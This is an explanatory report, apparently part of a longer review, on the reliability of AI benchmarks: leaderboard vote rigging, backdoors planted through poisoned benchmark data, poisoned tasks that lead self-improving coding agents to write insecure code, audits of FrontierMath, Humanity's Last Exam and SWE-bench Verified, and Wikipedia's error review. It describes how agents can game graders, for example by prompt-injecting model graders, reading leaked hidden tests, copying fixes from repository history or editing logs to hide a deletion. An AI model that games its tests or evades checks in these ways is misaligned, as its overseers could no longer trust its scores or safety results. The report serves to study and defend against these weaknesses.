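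Two studies published in January 2025 found this protection weak. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers to recognise a chosen model from the words in its responses. With the best prompts, the classifiers were more than 95% accurate for most models. The researchers then used a copy of the site's records, with about 1.7 million votes, to simulate an attacker who voted for the target model whenever the classifier recognised it and otherwise abstained.

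| Change in rank | Votes cast | Conversations needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th to 128th | 126 | 10,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

The attacker needs far more conversations than votes because a given model seldom appears in a random pair. Among the top five models, moving one place up or down took from 163 to 3,125 votes, depending on how close the neighbouring models were and how many votes they already had. Moving the fifth-placed model to the top took 3,127 votes, which is less than 0.2% of all votes on record but equal to 6.6% of the votes that model had already received. By comparison, roughly 2% of items reversed a ranking in the earlier test-suite example.

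Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, made the attack more efficient. Because the site fits all ratings together, a vote between two other models can also change the target model's rating. With 20,000 votes, exploiting every contest raised the target by about 10 places on average, compared with about 4 when exploiting only the target's own contests. According to the abstract, hundreds of votes can improve a ranking, but the main experiments used 20,000. That number includes every contest the attacker entered, so it is comparable to the table's conversation counts, not its vote counts.

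The 10-place result assumes that the attacker always knows which models are competing. In a more realistic simulation with 25 models and a trained classifier, the average gain was 3 or 5 places, depending on the strategy. Adding 100,000 genuine votes weakened the attack only slightly, lowering the target by about one place.

Both teams also tested defences:

- Huang and colleagues used a statistical test to flag users whose votes departed from the normal pattern. It caught attackers who voted at random when the target was absent, but not those who followed the public ranking. Publishing a slightly distorted ranking exposed the second group too, at the cost of a less accurate ranking for everyone.
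- Min and colleagues suspended users who cast the same vote many times in a row, which removed 80% of the gain from the simplest attack.
- They also discarded votes that contradicted past results. Under the strictest setting, which ignored a win by any model with less than a 30% chance of winning, their best attacks still gained 6 or 7 places. Such a filter also throws out honest votes, up to three in ten in the closest of the affected pairings.

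Huang and colleagues reported the weakness to Chatbot Arena in August 2024, and Min and colleagues did so a month later. The site already had bot protection, limits on how fast a user could vote and some detection of malicious users. While working with Huang and colleagues, its operators began to add logins and reCAPTCHA, a test that separates people from programs. The operators said they knew of no attempt to manipulate the ranking.

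The simulations left out most of these protections, so the vote counts show how many false votes it takes to change a model's rank, not what an attack on the live site would cost. Huang and colleagues estimate that without any protections the main expense would be about $440 to build the classifier. If the site ignored repeated prompts, each new prompt would cost the attacker about $2.20. Moving the fifth-placed model to first would then cost about $6,900 if only the votes needed new prompts, or about $450,000 if every conversation did. Even so, the researchers don't think the site can stop a well-funded attacker, who could hire many people to vote. A test suite that let its users vote on which items are sound would have the same problem, probably with far fewer honest votes to outweigh the false ones.

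### Poisoned models and poisoned training data

An attacker can also submit a model with a hidden fault, without tampering with votes or tests. Suri, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting Leaderboards for Large-Scale Distribution of Malicious Models*, trained a small language model on 198 public test questions and 100 poisoned examples. They calculated that this would raise its rank on a public leaderboard from 59th to 27th, but they never submitted the models. The trained model inserted a phishing link into 90% of the product-review summaries it wrote.

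The leaderboard could not reveal the fault because none of its questions triggered it, but its public questions did help the model climb. When the team poisoned a speech model for a leaderboard with private reference recordings, the speech model fell from 15th to 20th place. Private test data therefore removed the boost but did not expose the fault, and the model still ranked well enough to attract users.

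Poisoned tests become more dangerous when developers use them as training data. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) used such data to implant backdoors, behaviours that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. Developers normally have no special reason to choose poisoned data, but training on BenchDoor data also raises the model's benchmark score.

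The team used three existing benchmarks. In MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, an unusual format for the answer labels made the model choose the first option. In TweetEval, where the model labels tweets as positive, neutral or negative, any text about AI made it answer "negative". FalseReject, the closest of the three to a safety test, checks whether models wrongly refuse harmless questions on sensitive subjects. There, the backdoor made the model refuse questions about preventing self-harm or reducing the harm from drugs.

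For each benchmark, the poison could reach the model in five ways. The developer might train on:

- a poisoned training set, while the test itself stayed honest
- the poisoned test items themselves
- paraphrases of those items
- paraphrases left after a filter had removed any that were too similar to the originals
- a poisoned training set whose maker had also rigged the test to reward it

With two models, this made 30 configurations. The benchmark score rose in all of them, by 2 to 53 percentage points, and the backdoor worked on 82–100% of new inputs that contained the trigger. The largest score gains came from training on the test items, which is ordinary contamination. The configurations with a poisoned training set and an untampered test give the fairest measure of the incentive. In those configurations, the score rose by 2 to 37 points, and the backdoor worked at least 92% of the time.

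Paraphrasing and filtering left the backdoor at least 90% effective. The filter compares sequences of words to find copies of test items, so there was no particular reason to expect it to catch poison. Paraphrasing removed triggers made of rare or invisible characters but almost always preserved triggers that were part of a question's layout or topic.

Wu and colleagues also tried two standard methods for detecting poisoned examples. One flags inputs to which a language model assigns low probability, on the theory that tampering makes text unusual. With false alarms limited to 5%, it found 2.8% of the poisoned MMLU items and none of the other poisoned items. The second flags examples that a model still gets wrong after training, but the poisoned examples were easier to learn than the clean ones.

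The second method failed so consistently that it may be useful in reverse. A detector can be scored by the chance that it ranks a random poisoned example as more suspicious than a random clean one, with 0.5 equivalent to guessing. This method scored 0.029, 0.000 and 0.000 on the three benchmarks, so looking for unusually easy examples would have separated the two groups almost perfectly. The researchers acknowledge that reversing the filter may help. However, a defender would need to know in advance which direction to use and would first have to train a model on the suspect data.

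The poisoning rates ranged from 2% to 10%, but the 2% for FalseReject is a share of all 13,300 training examples, most of which were general instructions unrelated to the benchmark. The poisoned examples were all among the 1,300 on sensitive subjects and made up about a fifth of them. Lower doses gave mixed results. In tests on one of the models, training directly on 5,000 MMLU items, 50 of them poisoned, produced a backdoor that worked 56% of the time. With 50 poisoned items among 2,500 in TweetEval, it worked less than 8% of the time.

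The results have other limitations. The models had only about 3 and 4 billion parameters, and the team ran each configuration once. When the team instead trained models to prefer one response over another, the backdoors worked at most 30% of the time. The poisoned data also creates a backdoor only if a developer trains on it, and the study did not test whether a higher score would persuade anyone to do so. A laboratory that uses a suite only to evaluate its models would get some wrong scores from the poisoned items, but its models would not acquire the backdoor.

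Ordinary review might also stop this attack, though Wu and colleagues did not try reviewing the data. Every poisoned example had a wrong answer, so a person checking the answers would have a good chance of noticing. If 5% of a suite's items were poisoned, a random sample of 150 would have less than a 1 in 2,000 chance of including none of them. The reviewer might still mistake them for honest errors, especially in FalseReject, where a needless refusal looks like ordinary caution.

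### Tests for agents that rewrite themselves

*Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (Roesner and Kohno, 2026) describes an attack that uses tests with valid solutions, so checking the answers would not stop it. The attack targeted three experimental coding agents that improve themselves. Each agent attempts a benchmark, studies its failures and rewrites its instructions or tools before the next round, while its language model stays the same.

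The main poisoned benchmark had five tasks, each asking for code to fetch a web page. Such code normally checks the site's certificate to confirm it has reached the real site. The test servers used certificates that no recognised authority had issued, so only code that skipped the check could pass. Skipping it can be reasonable for a company's internal server, but on the open internet it lets an attacker intercept the connection. After several rounds on this benchmark, each agent solved ten ordinary tasks three times. None of those tasks called for skipping the check.

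| Agent | Language model | Unsafe solutions in each run |
|---|---|---|
| Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA) | Qwen3.5-397B | 30 of 30; 30 of 30 |
| SICA | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 of 30 |
| Hyperagents | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 of 30; 30 of 30 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, altered | Qwen3.5-397B | 30 of 30; 30 of 30 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, altered | gpt-oss-120b | 0 of 30; 0 of 30 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, altered | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 30; 0 of 30 |

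Agents that trained on a clean version of the benchmark wrote no unsafe solutions. The Darwin Gödel Machine is marked as altered because the researchers had to rewrite part of its internal prompt, which a real attacker could not do. The original prompt told the agent to look for general improvements and avoid fixes for particular tasks. Its developers meant this to prevent overfitting, but it also seems to have protected against poisoning. Even after the rewrite, the attack worked with only one of the three language models.

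Several other attacks failed. Of the five kinds of security flaw Roesner and Kohno first considered, three did not get past preliminary checks. A fourth, a hidden command that exports all of a program's records, appeared in 12 of 30 solutions in one run of the altered Darwin Gödel Machine but never took hold in the other two agents. Two later benchmarks partly succeeded. One led the agents to accept data without verifying its digital signature, in 43 of 48 solutions for the altered Darwin Gödel Machine, 15 for SICA and 35 for Hyperagents. The other encouraged unsafe ways of loading configuration files.

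Automated review did little to help. SICA has a committee of three language-model reviewers that examines each proposed change, and the committee approved the instruction to skip certificate checks. In a separate trial, the researchers added a fourth reviewer told to veto anything insecure. It approved the first harmful change because the agent would otherwise fail the benchmark, then blocked the next one. All the reviewers could see that the change raised the score, which may explain the approvals.

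The researchers then removed the poisoned benchmark and let one contaminated version of each agent keep improving itself. After further rounds on a clean benchmark, the altered Darwin Gödel Machine still wrote unsafe code in 28 of 30 solutions, and the other two agents did so in all 30. A general security benchmark, to which the researchers had added a task on certificates, made almost no difference. A benchmark that specifically penalised the fault reduced the counts to 8 for the altered Darwin Gödel Machine and zero for the others, but only Hyperagents deleted the harmful instruction completely. The researchers had to know exactly what the poison did to design that last benchmark. A maintainer who withdraws a bad test therefore needs to tell users what was wrong with it, because removing the test won't repair an agent that has already learned from it.

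Roesner and Kohno leave open the most important question for a crowdsourced suite, which is whether a few poisoned tasks among many sound ones would have any effect. All five tasks in the main benchmark pushed the agent towards the same fault, whereas a hostile contributor would usually control only a small part of a suite. Roesner and Kohno also ran each combination only once or twice, on research systems that, as far as they know, nobody uses to produce working software.

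The researchers found one fault by accident that nobody had planted. While solving tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 searched the code repository's history and found the hidden tests and reference solutions. The same leak affected both Hyperagents and the Darwin Gödel Machine. The Hyperagents developers confirmed the problem and the proposed fix, deleting the history from the agent's workspace. The researchers noticed the leak only because they read the records of how the model had reached its answers.

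### From planted errors to real ones

A maintainer who knows the catch rate for planted errors can estimate how many real ones remain. Suppose reviewers find 24 of 40 planted errors, or 60%, and also find 30 real errors in the same batch. If real errors are as easy to spot as planted ones, the batch contained about 50 real errors, and about 20 remain. This estimate is rough because, with only 40 planted errors, the true catch rate could plausibly be from 45% to 75%, which puts the original number of real errors between 40 and 67.

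The estimate is much less reliable for deliberate attacks, because the catch rate depends on how hard the attacker tries to hide. Editors caught all of Halavais's changes but at most about half of Magnus's, probably in part because Magnus took care that finding one false claim wouldn't lead editors to the others. Someone with months to prepare could do better than either, as the person behind the xz backdoor did after gaining the trust of a widely used software project.

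Planting errors also can't show how often real attackers try, because the experimenter decides how many attacks there are. Only operating records can show that, and they leave out attacks that nobody noticed. Chatbot Arena's statement that it knew of no manipulation is therefore weak evidence that none had happened, particularly since the basic version of the statistical test failed to detect attackers who followed the public ranking. None of the studies described here documents a real case of a poisoned safety test, but maintainers may have mistaken some poisoned items for honest errors and corrected them without recording an attack.

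## Audits: how many errors re-checking finds in published test sets

An audit re-checks a published test collection for mistakes the test writers made themselves, whereas planted errors show how well reviewers catch mistakes made on purpose. Auditors usually have more time or better tools than the first reviewers had. Most large audits cover tests of mathematics, science and programming, where an auditor can often establish the right answer. These tests measure ability, not safety, but they have the same parts as a safety test and usually pass through some review before release.

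### FrontierMath: written and vetted by experts

FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. More than 60 mathematicians helped develop it, and a program checks each answer. Expert mathematicians were reviewing every problem for correctness and ambiguity when *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) introduced the set. A second review of a random subsample found errors in about 1 problem in 20. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* gives the original estimate as 7%, counting fatal ambiguities and faults in the answer key or the checking program.

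Both estimates were far too low. In May 2026 Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch believed that most of the flags were valid, but held back new scores until people had reviewed the problems thoroughly. A month later it released a second version, with the changes listed in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026).

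| Part of the set | Problems in version 1 | Corrected | Removed | Share affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 43% |
| Tier 4, the hardest | 50 | 12 | 7 | 38% |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 42% |

The final share is higher than the share flagged in May, so either the AI review found more errors after May or the human reviewers found some it had missed. Epoch's announcements do not include the number of flags the human reviewers rejected, so the false-alarm rate is unknown.

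If the 42% figure is right, the second reviewers in 2024 caught only about one error in eight. This comparison is rough because Epoch added problems after 2024 and may have changed what it counted as an error. Still, if reviewers catch anywhere near that few errors, finding none in a random sample would give little assurance that the test set is accurate.

Outside readers did little better at finding errors in the problems they could see. The first sample problem that Epoch published contained a meaningless formula. According to *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, a post on the forum LessWrong, its author was apparently the first to report the mistake, and the mathematician who wrote the problem confirmed it. In January 2026, Epoch fixed two Tier 4 problems and another public sample, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. Several models had answered that sample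 correctly as worded, but their answer did not match the answer key.

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the corrections raised all models' scores but left their ranking similar. Before the audit, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro had set a record of 50% on Tiers 1–3. Only 172 of the 300 problems in those tiers (57%) needed no correction, so the model was probably much closer to the highest possible score than people realised. Claude Fable 5, a newer model from Anthropic, scored 87% on the corrected problems.

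OpenAI also paid for FrontierMath, a benchmark that ranks its models. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 of the problems. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the arrangement, and many of the contributing mathematicians did not know about it. When Epoch AI published *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, OpenAI had access to all 290 unpublished problems in Tiers 1–3 and the solutions to 237 of them. In Tier 4, it had access to 28 of the 48 unpublished problems, with their solutions.

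Epoch holds out the rest as a check. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the Tiers 1–3 problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the others. In Tier 4, it solved 25% and 55%, respectively. Epoch found neither difference statistically significant. The margin of error on the Tiers 1–3 difference is about 15 points, so the check could easily miss a modest advantage. The contract also bars Epoch from showing the commissioned problems to other parties without OpenAI's written permission, which limits who can look for errors.

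### Humanity's Last Exam: built from open submissions

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very hard questions across many academic subjects. Its organisers, the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, invited submissions from anyone with the expertise and offered $500,000 in prizes. Contributors entered a question, an answer and a rationale for it. The submission site tested the question on several leading models and rejected it if they answered correctly. About 70,000 attempts produced roughly 13,000 questions that the models got wrong. Experts then reviewed these in two rounds, but they did not have to fully verify a rationale if that would take more than about five minutes.

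The first filter keeps hard questions but also those with wrong answer keys, because a model that answers them correctly will not match the key. Suppose that 5% of submissions have a wrong key (an invented figure), and that models fail all of these and 15% of the rest. About 19% of submissions then pass the filter, which is close to the real proportion, and 26% of those that pass have a wrong key. A filter based on model failure can therefore turn a small error rate into a large one before any human reviewer sees the questions.

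Several teams have since tried to measure the errors that remained. The organisers' audit found that experts disagreed with about 15% of the published answers. In 2025 FutureHouse, a non-profit laboratory that builds AI tools for science, used human experts and an AI agent that searches the literature to check the text-only chemistry and biology questions. It estimated that published research contradicted about 29% of the answers.

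Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, found wrong reference answers while preparing an experiment on how well models check each other's reasoning. They started with 228 physics questions and left out any that had images, had multiple-choice answers or needed no multi-step reasoning. Among the remaining 99, they found 16 with reference answers that were wrong or physically impossible.

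Even within that study, the error rate depends on what counts as an error. After setting aside nine of the 99 questions for a pilot, the team dropped 11 more because they were ill-posed, described an imaginary physics too loosely or had more than one defensible answer. One question about metal fatigue required a maximum number of load cycles. The answer key used 10 million, but 1 million is equally standard. The team kept the other 79 questions and corrected the answers to 14 of them. In total, 25 of the 90 questions (28%) were defective or had wrong answers.

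*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the largest audit and covers all 2,500 HLE questions. Outside experts judged the question, answer and rationale separately, several leading models attempted each question eight times, and in-house experts made the final decision. A question passed unchanged only if they found no fault in it or its answer and no serious ambiguity. If a question seemed repairable, two expert teams independently proposed corrections, and the in-house experts chose or combined them.

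| Audit | Questions covered | What the auditors counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisers | Sample from the exam | Answers with which experts disagreed | About 15% |
| FutureHouse | Text-only chemistry and biology | Answers that published research contradicts | About 29% |
| Yeadon and colleagues | 99 multi-step physics questions | Wrong or unphysical answers | 16% |
| Zhai and colleagues | All 2,500 | Questions kept unchanged | 668 (27%) |
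| | | Questions revised | 1,143 (46%) |
| | | Questions left uncertain | 689 (28%) |

The 73% figure from the last three rows includes exam questions that may not be wrong. "Uncertain" covers questions on which experts could not agree and questions outside their competence. Zhai and colleagues attempted repairs only in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, and placed questions from fields with more subjective standards in the uncertain group. Some revisions also left the answer unchanged. Eight models scored 7–10 percentage points higher on average after the revision, and 30–40 points higher on items whose original question or answer was wrong. If scores on the other items barely moved, the wrong items made up about a quarter of the total. That is close to the 28% from physics and the 29% from chemistry and biology, though the three figures measure slightly different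 things.

All the researchers behind *HLE-Verified* work at Alibaba, many of them on its Qwen models, so a developer was revising a test that developers use to advertise their products. The experts also knew how models had answered when they made their decisions. This could have swayed them towards the models' answers when they were unsure, and part of the rise in scores would then come from changing the answers to match the models'. The team used model output only as supporting evidence and published a checkable record of each revision. An independent group could settle whether this happened with fairly little work by re-examining a random sample of the 1,143 revisions.

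Experts don't always agree about where a fault lies. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), physics PhD students reviewed 250 questions on which a grader had rejected a model's answer, and decided whether the benchmark, the grader or the model was at fault. When two students reviewed the same question, they chose the same category 71% of the time, and a third reviewer decided the rest. All of them could see an AI-written preliminary review, which may have increased their agreement. An audit with one reviewer per item could therefore report a noticeably different error rate if an equally competent reviewer checked the same items instead.

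### Programming and agent tests

SWE-bench Verified shows that heavy review before release can still miss serious faults. In each of its 500 tasks, a model must fix a real problem reported in an open-source software project. Hidden programs, called tests, then check whether the fix works. OpenAI created the set in 2024 from 1,699 tasks in an older benchmark. Three software engineers independently reviewed each task, and OpenAI discarded those with faults.

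In February 2026 the company stopped reporting scores on it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any fault they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138:

- In 35.5%, the checks were too narrow and rejected correct solutions. One task imported a function called "get_annotation", a name that the problem description never mentioned, so a fix that used any other name failed.
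- In 18.8%, the checks were too wide and required extra work. One original fix had solved three problems, and the checks covered all three, but the task described only one.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

The 59.4% covers only the 138 tasks OpenAI audited, all of which o3 often failed. It amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the full 500. The 362 unaudited tasks may contain more faults, particularly checks that accept wrong solutions, which an audit of failed tasks would not find.

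OpenAI also found contamination, and the two problems made each other worse. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. In one, the checks required a parameter that the description didn't mention, and the model's written reasoning showed that it had learned of the parameter from the software's release notes. A check for an unstated requirement can therefore pass a model that has seen the original fix and fail one that works from the description.

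Agent tests have a further weakness, because the model acts inside a computer system and may be able to interfere with its own grading. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) built BenchJack, a tool that looks for ways to do this. An AI coding agent first maps how a benchmark runs and where the grader handles anything the tested agent controls. It then searches for eight kinds of flaw and writes an exploit, a program that tries to get the highest possible score without doing any of the tasks. The exploit must follow the benchmark's official procedure and can only do what a tested agent could do.

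| Kind of flaw | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Isolation failure | The agent and the grader share an environment, so the agent can change how grading works |
| Answers shipped with the test | The agent can reach the reference solution |
| Remote code execution | The grader runs code or data that the agent supplies |
| Prompt injection | The agent's output contains text that persuades a model grader to pass it |
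| Weak string matching | Certain words earn a pass whatever the rest of the response says |
| Gaps in the grading logic | The grader checks something easier than the intended task |
| Trusting untrusted output | The grader accepts results that the agent could have altered |
| Excessive permissions | The agent has powers it does not need, such as full control of the test machine |

BenchJack reported 219 flaws in ten popular benchmarks and got nearly perfect scores on nine of them. On SWE-bench Verified, it used a nine-line file that the testing software loads automatically and that changes every result to a pass. Most of the 219 flaws affected either a single task or every task in a benchmark. A working exploit proves that the flaws it uses are real, but not that the other reported flaws are. The near-perfect scores also do not show that models were cheating to that extent, though some have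 cheated. IQuest-Coder-V1 got about a quarter of its correct SWE-bench answers by copying fixes from the project's history.

Repairs worked only when the benchmark had a sound design. After one round, nearly all the original exploits stopped working, but BenchJack found new ones when it attacked the repaired versions. The repairs had cut the share of exploitable tasks by more than half in only four benchmarks: AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro. Over three rounds of attack and repair, the exploitable share fell below 10% in all four and to zero in WebArena and OSWorld. Patching could not secure a benchmark that ran the agent and the grader in the same process, because the agent could always reach the grader by another route.

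"Zero" here means that BenchJack found nothing more. The attacker and the repairer both ran on Anthropic's Claude Code, so they may miss the same flaws, and another attacker might succeed. The same flaws could make a dangerous agent look safe. If a test for unauthorised file deletion relies on a log that the agent can edit, the agent can delete the file and then the log entry that records the deletion.

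### How automated audits choose suspects

Having experts re-check every item in a large suite costs too much, so auditors use models to pick the items that most need attention. How well this works depends on the signal auditors use.

EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) reports on a study in which Liang Yue and Eric Vance gave 5,406 questions from MMLU, the general-knowledge test, to 12 models from three companies. Of 69 disputed questions, 63 had wrong keys, and the models' shared answer was correct in 61. In *From Small to Large* (2026), a model audited 612 medical questions: 445 on which four leading models disagreed with one another, 107 that all 12 tested models had missed, and 60 that all 12 had solved. The study mixed the groups to hide from the auditor which questions were under suspicion.

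| Signal | Suspect questions | Faults confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Models share an answer that conflicts with the key (MMLU) | 69 | 63 (91%) |
| All 12 models miss the question, and at least eight choose the same other answer (medicine) | 94 | 59 (63%) |
| Four leading models disagree with one another (medicine) | 445 | 60 (13%) |

Models agreeing on an answer that differs from the key is a much stronger sign of an error than models disagreeing with each other, which often means that the question is hard. Even of the 60 faults in the last row, only four were wrong keys and two were outdated keys; 39 were ambiguous or flawed questions, and 15 were questions with another equally defensible answer. Removing all 125 questions with confirmed faults raised every model's accuracy by two to three points and left the ranking almost unchanged.

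A weakness of the medical figures is that the auditor was itself a language model, Claude Opus 5.5. The researchers released the flagged questions so that doctors could review them later. If language models make the same medical mistake, the auditor may make it too and wrongly confirm a fault in a correct answer key.

A model auditor can also be swayed by the key it is supposed to check. Yeadon and colleagues asked seven models to find errors in written solutions and gave them a supposedly correct final answer. When that answer was the solution's own wrong conclusion instead of the true answer, the share of faulty solutions the models flagged fell by 66 percentage points, to 39 points below the share flagged when they saw no answer. A false answer that contradicted a sound solution raised the share of sound solutions flagged by 58 points. The auditor in *From Small to Large* had to choose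 its own answer before judging the key, but it could already see the key. Hiding the key until the auditor has answered would be safer.

Other audits examine which models pass and fail each item. Item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, estimates an ability θ for each model and two properties for each item. In a common version, the chance of passing is 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b))), where b is the item's difficulty and a is its discrimination, or how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. A sound item has a positive a. If strong models fail an item more often than weak ones, a is negative, and one possible reason is a wrong answer key.

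*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) used this approach and traced some errors from one benchmark to another. MMLU-Pro had expanded older questions to ten answer options, using a language model to write the additional wrong ones. The conversion left one mathematics question with 198.7 metres marked as correct, although the right answer, 209.1 metres, was also an option. JudgeBench, a test of model graders, then copied the question with its wrong key. Correcting an item in one collection does not correct its copies, and maintainers can notify users of the copies only if someone has recorded where the item was reused.

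Cruder signals produce many false alarms. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) flagged statistics questions that at most one model had answered correctly. Two had wrong answer keys. The others were difficult, needed an image or referred to another question that the model could not see. In *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026), a program searched 31,312 groups of duplicate Taiwanese exam questions for copies with conflicting answers. It found 27, but only two were real conflicts. In 14 cases the copies had different pictures, so different answers were correct, and in nine the answers differed only in spacing or punctuation. Deleting every flagged question without reading it would have removed mostly good ones, including some of the hardest statistics questions.

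### Safety prompts

An auditor of a harmful request has to judge whether the request is clear, whether a refusal is the right response and whether the grader can recognise one, because there is usually no correct answer to look up. There is less evidence on such items than on mathematics or code, and much of it concerns repetition. AdvBench, a widely used list of 520 harmful requests that researchers produced largely with a language model, contains many slightly reworded requests for bomb-making instructions. The overlaps measured in *FUSE* and by Llewellyn and colleagues suggest that such repetition is common.

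The strongest automated signal, models unanimously disagreeing with the key, is also much less useful for safety tests. If 12 models all give an answer that differs from a medical key, the key is probably wrong. But if they all comply with a request labeled harmful, the label may be wrong, or the models may share a weakness, which is what safety tests are meant to find. Models trained on similar data by similar methods could easily have the same weakness. Negative discrimination is just as ambiguous, because a more capable model may fail a safety test by being better at carrying out the harmful task. Maintainers can use both signals to decide which items people should read first, but not to correct or delete items automatically.

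### Open and closed collections compared

These audits do not show whether open or closed collections contain more errors, because they did not all count the same things. FrontierMath, a closed set written by experts, needed changes to 42% of its problems. The narrower audits of Humanity's Last Exam, an open set, found wrong or disputed answers in roughly 15–29% of the questions they covered. Epoch's figure for FrontierMath includes every problem it had to change, even ambiguous ones, while most of the other figures refer to answers alone. Zhai and colleagues' broader count, 46% revised, is slightly higher than FrontierMath's.

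Difficulty probably affects the error rate more than who was allowed to contribute. A problem that takes a specialist days to solve can take nearly as long to check, and reviewers rarely have that much time. MMLU, whose questions are much easier, had 63 confirmed wrong answer keys in 5,406 questions, or 1.2%, though this is a minimum because the search covered only disputed questions. The measured rate also depends heavily on how thorough the audit is. The estimate for FrontierMath rose from about 5% to 42% between 2024 and 2026, a bigger change than any gap between the open and closed sets.

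A fair comparison would need one suite containing both items the maintainer commissioned and items collected from the public, matched for subject and difficulty and put through the same admission review. Auditors who did not know each item's origin would then check random samples of both.

A test collection that accepts questions from outsiders does not necessarily let outsiders read them. Outsiders could audit Humanity's Last Exam because its questions are public, and three groups did so within about two years. FrontierMath's users had to wait for Epoch to audit its own test. Keeping items hidden helps protect a test from contamination, but it leaves the maintainer with nearly all the work of finding errors, so the maintainer should budget for a second full review after release.

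## Operating record: Wikipedia

Anyone can edit most pages of Wikipedia, the online encyclopedia. Changes usually appear at once, and volunteers check them afterwards. Wikipedia's records therefore show how well review after publication works when very many people take part, and what happens in the smaller language editions, where few do. Each edition sets most of its own rules, and the non-profit Wikimedia Foundation runs the servers.

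### One bad edit

Most English Wikipedia pages show edits to readers immediately. If someone without an account changes a bridge's opening date from 1932 to 1923 on one of these pages, readers see the wrong date right away. Pages that attract frequent vandalism may have safeguards. An administrator, an experienced editor elected by other editors, can protect a page so that only established accounts can edit it. The two common thresholds on English Wikipedia are four days and ten edits, or 30 days and 500 edits. Some pages instead use "pending changes", which keeps the old version in public view until a trusted editor accepts the new one. German Wikipedia does this for nearly all its articles.

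A program called ClueBot NG scores new edits within seconds and reverses those that look most like vandalism. A changed digit looks like an honest correction, so the bot would probably leave it alone. Volunteers called patrollers also watch a list of recent changes, helped by models that flag suspicious ones. Wikipedia keeps every earlier version of a page and records who changed it, so a patroller can undo an edit with one click. The edit to the bridge article also shows up for anyone who has that page on their watchlist, a personal list of pages to monitor.

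If all these people miss the error, it stays until a reader compares the date with the cited source. There should be a source to check, because Wikipedia requires one for any fact that someone might dispute. Whoever finds the error can look through the contributor's other edits for more altered dates. If several accounts seem to belong to one person, editors can request an investigation, in which a few specially trusted volunteers compare technical data such as network addresses.

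ClueBot NG reverses edits without human review, so its operators have to decide how many good edits it may wrongly reverse. According to the bot's Wikipedia page, *User:ClueBot NG*, it catches about 55% of vandalism if it may wrongly reverse 0.25% of good edits, and about 40% if the limit is 0.1%. The operators lowered the limit from 0.25% to 0.1%. If 5% of a million edits were vandalism (a hypothetical share), the change would spare 1,425 good edits and leave 7,500 more bad ones for people to find.

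A small false-positive rate can also be misleading. In Wikipedia's bot approval request for ClueBot NG, *Bots/Requests for approval/ClueBot NG/Trial 2* (2010), one editor misread the bot's 0.25% false-positive rate as the share of its reversals that were mistakes. In the same million edits, the bot would reverse 27,500 bad edits and 2,375 good ones, so about 8% of its reversals would be mistakes. Maintainers who use an automatic filter on submitted tests should report both figures, because contributors will care about the second.

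The bot broke down four times in early 2011, which let the researchers R. Stuart Geiger and Aaron Halfaker measure what it contributed. The typical time to reverse a bad edit almost doubled during the outages, but people eventually reversed most of what the bot would have caught. The bot therefore mainly sped up reversals, which shortened the time that readers saw vandalism.

### Hoaxes that lasted

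Vandalism is often obvious, so a better test of later review is a hoax, an article about something that does not exist. *Disinformation on the Web* (Kumar, West and Leskovec, 2016) examines 21,218 articles that English Wikipedia editors had flagged as hoaxes and then deleted. Since November 2007, trusted editors have patrolled new articles, checking 80% within an hour of creation and 95% within a day.

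Editors flagged 90% of the hoaxes within an hour of this check, 92% within a day, 94% within a week and 96% within a month. One in a hundred lasted more than a year. A hoax that survived its first day had a 50% chance of lasting at least another month and an 18% chance of lasting at least another year. Planted-error trials on Wikipedia found a similar split between false claims that editors fix quickly and those that stay for a long time.

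These percentages leave out hoaxes that nobody had found. Kumar and colleagues discovered some of them by running their own detection program over Wikipedia's history, so the true catch rate is lower. The figures also cover only whole articles, because Wikipedia has no label for a single false fact, such as the wrong bridge date, in an otherwise accurate article.

Most surviving hoaxes had few readers, but 375 had more than 1,000 views and 24 had more than 10,000. An article about an invented war, the "Bicholim conflict", held Wikipedia's "good article" status for five years before someone exposed it in 2012. "Jar'Edo Wens", an invented Aboriginal god, appeared as real in at least one non-fiction book. Hoaxes with more daily views tended to be caught sooner, but the correlation was weak (−0.23). Popularity is therefore a poor substitute for review, and even a widely used test suite could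 keep a bad item for years.

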